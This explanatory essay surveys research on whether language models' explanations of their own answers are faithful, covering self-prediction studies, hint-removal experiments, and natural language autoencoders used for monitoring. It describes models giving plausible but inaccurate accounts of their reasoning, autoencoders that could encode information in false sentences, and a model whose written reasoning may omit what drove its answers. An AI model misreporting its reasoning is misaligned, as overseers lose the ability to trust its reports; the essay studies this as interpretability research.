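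A model can give a sensible explanation that doesn't describe the process it used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal pathways estimated the total, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together, they produced 95. When asked how it had got this answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

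The schoolbook method does give 95, so the explanation justifies the answer. But an outsider who had never seen the model's activations would have given the same explanation, because textbooks explain addition this way. In this case, the model had apparently learned how to add separately from how people describe adding.

### Predicting itself

Binder and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), tested whether a model can learn to predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. They trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. They then compared both sets of predictions with what the first model actually did in those situations. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it had information that the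 records didn't contain.

But it may not have needed any knowledge of how it makes decisions. To predict whether it would choose option A, a model could work through the question as if answering it and see which option it favoured. This can produce good predictions, but they come from a new attempt at the question rather than a memory of an earlier one.

A model may also predict itself well simply because it is similar to itself. Song and colleagues (2025) asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their judgements with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. Each model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did, once the researchers accounted for how similar the models were. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models.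 It attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts, but doesn't consider it evidence that they are aware of how they process information.

A near-identical model's report on why a model gave an answer could be just as useful to a reader as the model's own report, since both models would compute nearly the same activations from the same text.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using weights that the researchers had set. A model might learn to give a flat's ceiling height three times as much weight as its distance from work, so an outsider who guessed from what people usually want in a flat would do badly. The models could report their weights to some extent, and further training made these reports more accurate. But as Singh and colleagues point out, an outsider could estimate the weights by observing enough of the model's choices, which is how the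 researchers measured them. The model therefore has an advantage only over someone who sees a single conversation.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) addresses a similar task on a wider range of behaviours. It trains models to report habits they picked up in training, including ones their developers never intended. It leaves for future work whether these reports contain anything that an outsider couldn't learn from the training data.

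In some experiments, researchers record the activity associated with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and add it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. They then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. In some trials, the model names the concept, which an outsider could not learn from the conversation because it appears nowhere in the text. This is good evidence that models can sometimes report on their activations. But the researchers ask the model to look for something unusual, and the model might not use this ability when someone just asks why it gave an answer.

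### Trained on its own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to report causes that the researchers had established by experiment. In one task, a multiple-choice question came with a line such as "Hint: B". The researchers ran Qwen3-8B with and without the hint to see whether its most likely answer changed. They then trained a copy of the same model to predict this result, and gave the outsider, Llama 3.1 8B, the same training.

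In another task, the model completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a similar sentence about Rome. The trained models had to predict whether the output would change and, if so, to what. The table shows how often they got the whole prediction right.

| Model making the prediction | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
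|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although its answer changed in roughly half. It did much worse than a trained outsider. Most explanations that users see come from models without such training.

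On the simpler question of whether the hint had changed the answer, the trained copy scored 87.0 and Llama, the outsider, scored 70.5 on a measure that weights both outcomes equally. If these were ordinary accuracy rates, with errors equally common in both directions, a report that the hint had mattered would have a likelihood ratio of 87/13, or about 6.7, when it came from the copy and 2.4 when it came from Llama. Llama could therefore make a useful guess, but the copy had considerably better information.

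The copy may have got this information by answering the question again without the hint. It could then give the right reason for the original decision without remembering it. The experiment used the model's most likely answer, so chance played no part. If Qwen3-8B answers B with the hint and C without it, the hint made the difference. When a model picks its answers partly by chance, the same method would show only how the hint changes the probabilities.

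Li and colleagues also had models describe what kinds of text activated particular patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B. A trained copy of this model scored 76.2 out of 100, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. But two closely related models, Llama 3 8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, but 74.1 after the researchers trained a way to translate between the two models' activations. The advantage seems to come from having activations similar to those being described. Singh and colleagues attribute this to how the models are built, since a different model has to translate activations that a copy can use directly. They argue that it isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. Even if they are right, the descriptions are no less accurate.

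Mayne and colleagues compared models' ordinary explanations of their own decisions with explanations written by other models. The other models' explanations gave simulators most of the same benefit, but a model's own explanations were consistently more helpful, even when the other models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from a model's access to its earlier reasoning. But the Gemma 3 models' own explanations also had a significant advantage, and those models didn't reason before answering.

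### More than a guess?

One view is that explanations given afterwards are only ever guesses. Models learn to write them by imitating people, who had no activations to consult, and a plausible story usually satisfies the reader. When a model explains its behaviour correctly, it may know its own habits, work through the question again or share an outsider's sense of what normally matters, none of which requires a record of the original decision. The addition example fits this view, as does Qwen3-8B's failure, before training, to recognise the effect of hints.

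This is a strong argument against trusting an explanation just because it sounds right, but "only ever guesses" goes too far. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B could tell whether a hint had changed the answer to a particular question much more reliably than an outsider with the same training. Someone who wants to know whether the hint mattered can use that report even if the copy worked the decision out again instead of remembering it.

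The evidence for trained self-report is still narrow. Li and colleagues could train it only on causes they had already measured. A model that can recognise the effect of a hint may go back to guessing when the cause is a postcode or an ambiguous word, and its explanations might sound just as confident. Training could also teach it which hints usually work, which would explain why even the outsider did fairly well. Researchers would therefore need a new outsider comparison for each kind of cause. Li and colleagues want people to check such reports with experiments when the stakes are high.

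### Turning activations into text

Another option is not to ask the model for its reasons at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that turns activations into text. It consists of two networks, which both begin as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the networks for making the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to the original activation $h$. The researchers measure success by

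$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The score is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it is perfect. Their tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The tool can describe an activation from before the model has written its answer, without being given that answer. The description therefore doesn't have to make the answer look reasonable, although the activation may already contain information about that answer, as experiments with probes have shown.

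In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the tool's description mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". A person could have guessed this from "carrot" and "grab it", so the match alone proves little. The researchers therefore changed the description to be about a mouse and a house, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, the model usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the researchers report that this kind of steering succeeded only about half the time.

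The tool has also helped explain a real fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model believed the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English paired with untranslated replies. The faulty data supported the explanation independently of anything the model had written about itself.

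But the descriptions often contain false details. For example, the tool might describe a text about a royal dynasty by naming a king the text doesn't mention. Readers can check such claims against the text, but they can't directly check a claim about what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore pay more attention to themes that recur across several neighbouring tokens, which are more likely to be right.

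A good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true either. The second network only has to recover the activation, so the two networks could use false sentences as a code. The tool starts from another Claude model's guesses about what the activations contain. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a version for a smaller model that started from implausible statements instead. It reconstructed activations nearly as well, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a method can pass some standard tests of such tools without access to the model's activations. These tools therefore need an outsider comparison too.

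Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that tools for turning activations into text are proving practical and that Anthropic bases some of its monitoring on them. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team is interested in them partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what it does write may leave out more of what determined its answers.

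### Reasons adopted afterwards

An explanation can also be useful without being a true report. Cushman (2020) calls such an explanation a useful fiction in *Rationalization Is Rational*, and argues that people's habits, instincts and social norms often contain useful information, even though they influence behaviour without reasoning. Suppose someone habitually avoids a street and then decides this is because the street is dangerous. The explanation may be false, since they were only following a habit. But if the habit developed for a good reason, they now have a belief they can use in other situations, such as giving a visitor directions.

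Choice blindness provides some evidence that people adopt reasons in this way. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people may come to prefer the option that the experimenter swapped in. Suppose a woman chooses a serious face, receives a smiling one and explains her choice by saying she likes smiles. If she then starts choosing smiling faces because of what she said, her explanation will be true of those later choices but still false of the first, when she chose the serious face.

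Developers could also use explanations to shape a model's later decisions. Li and colleagues suggest training models to behave as their explanations describe, even if those explanations were inaccurate when the models wrote them. Suppose a bank's program refuses an applicant because of their postcode but writes a letter giving low income as the reason. The bank could then retrain the program to consider only income. Its letters would become more accurate, and people could use them to predict its decisions. But the first applicant's letter would still give the wrong reason for the refusal.
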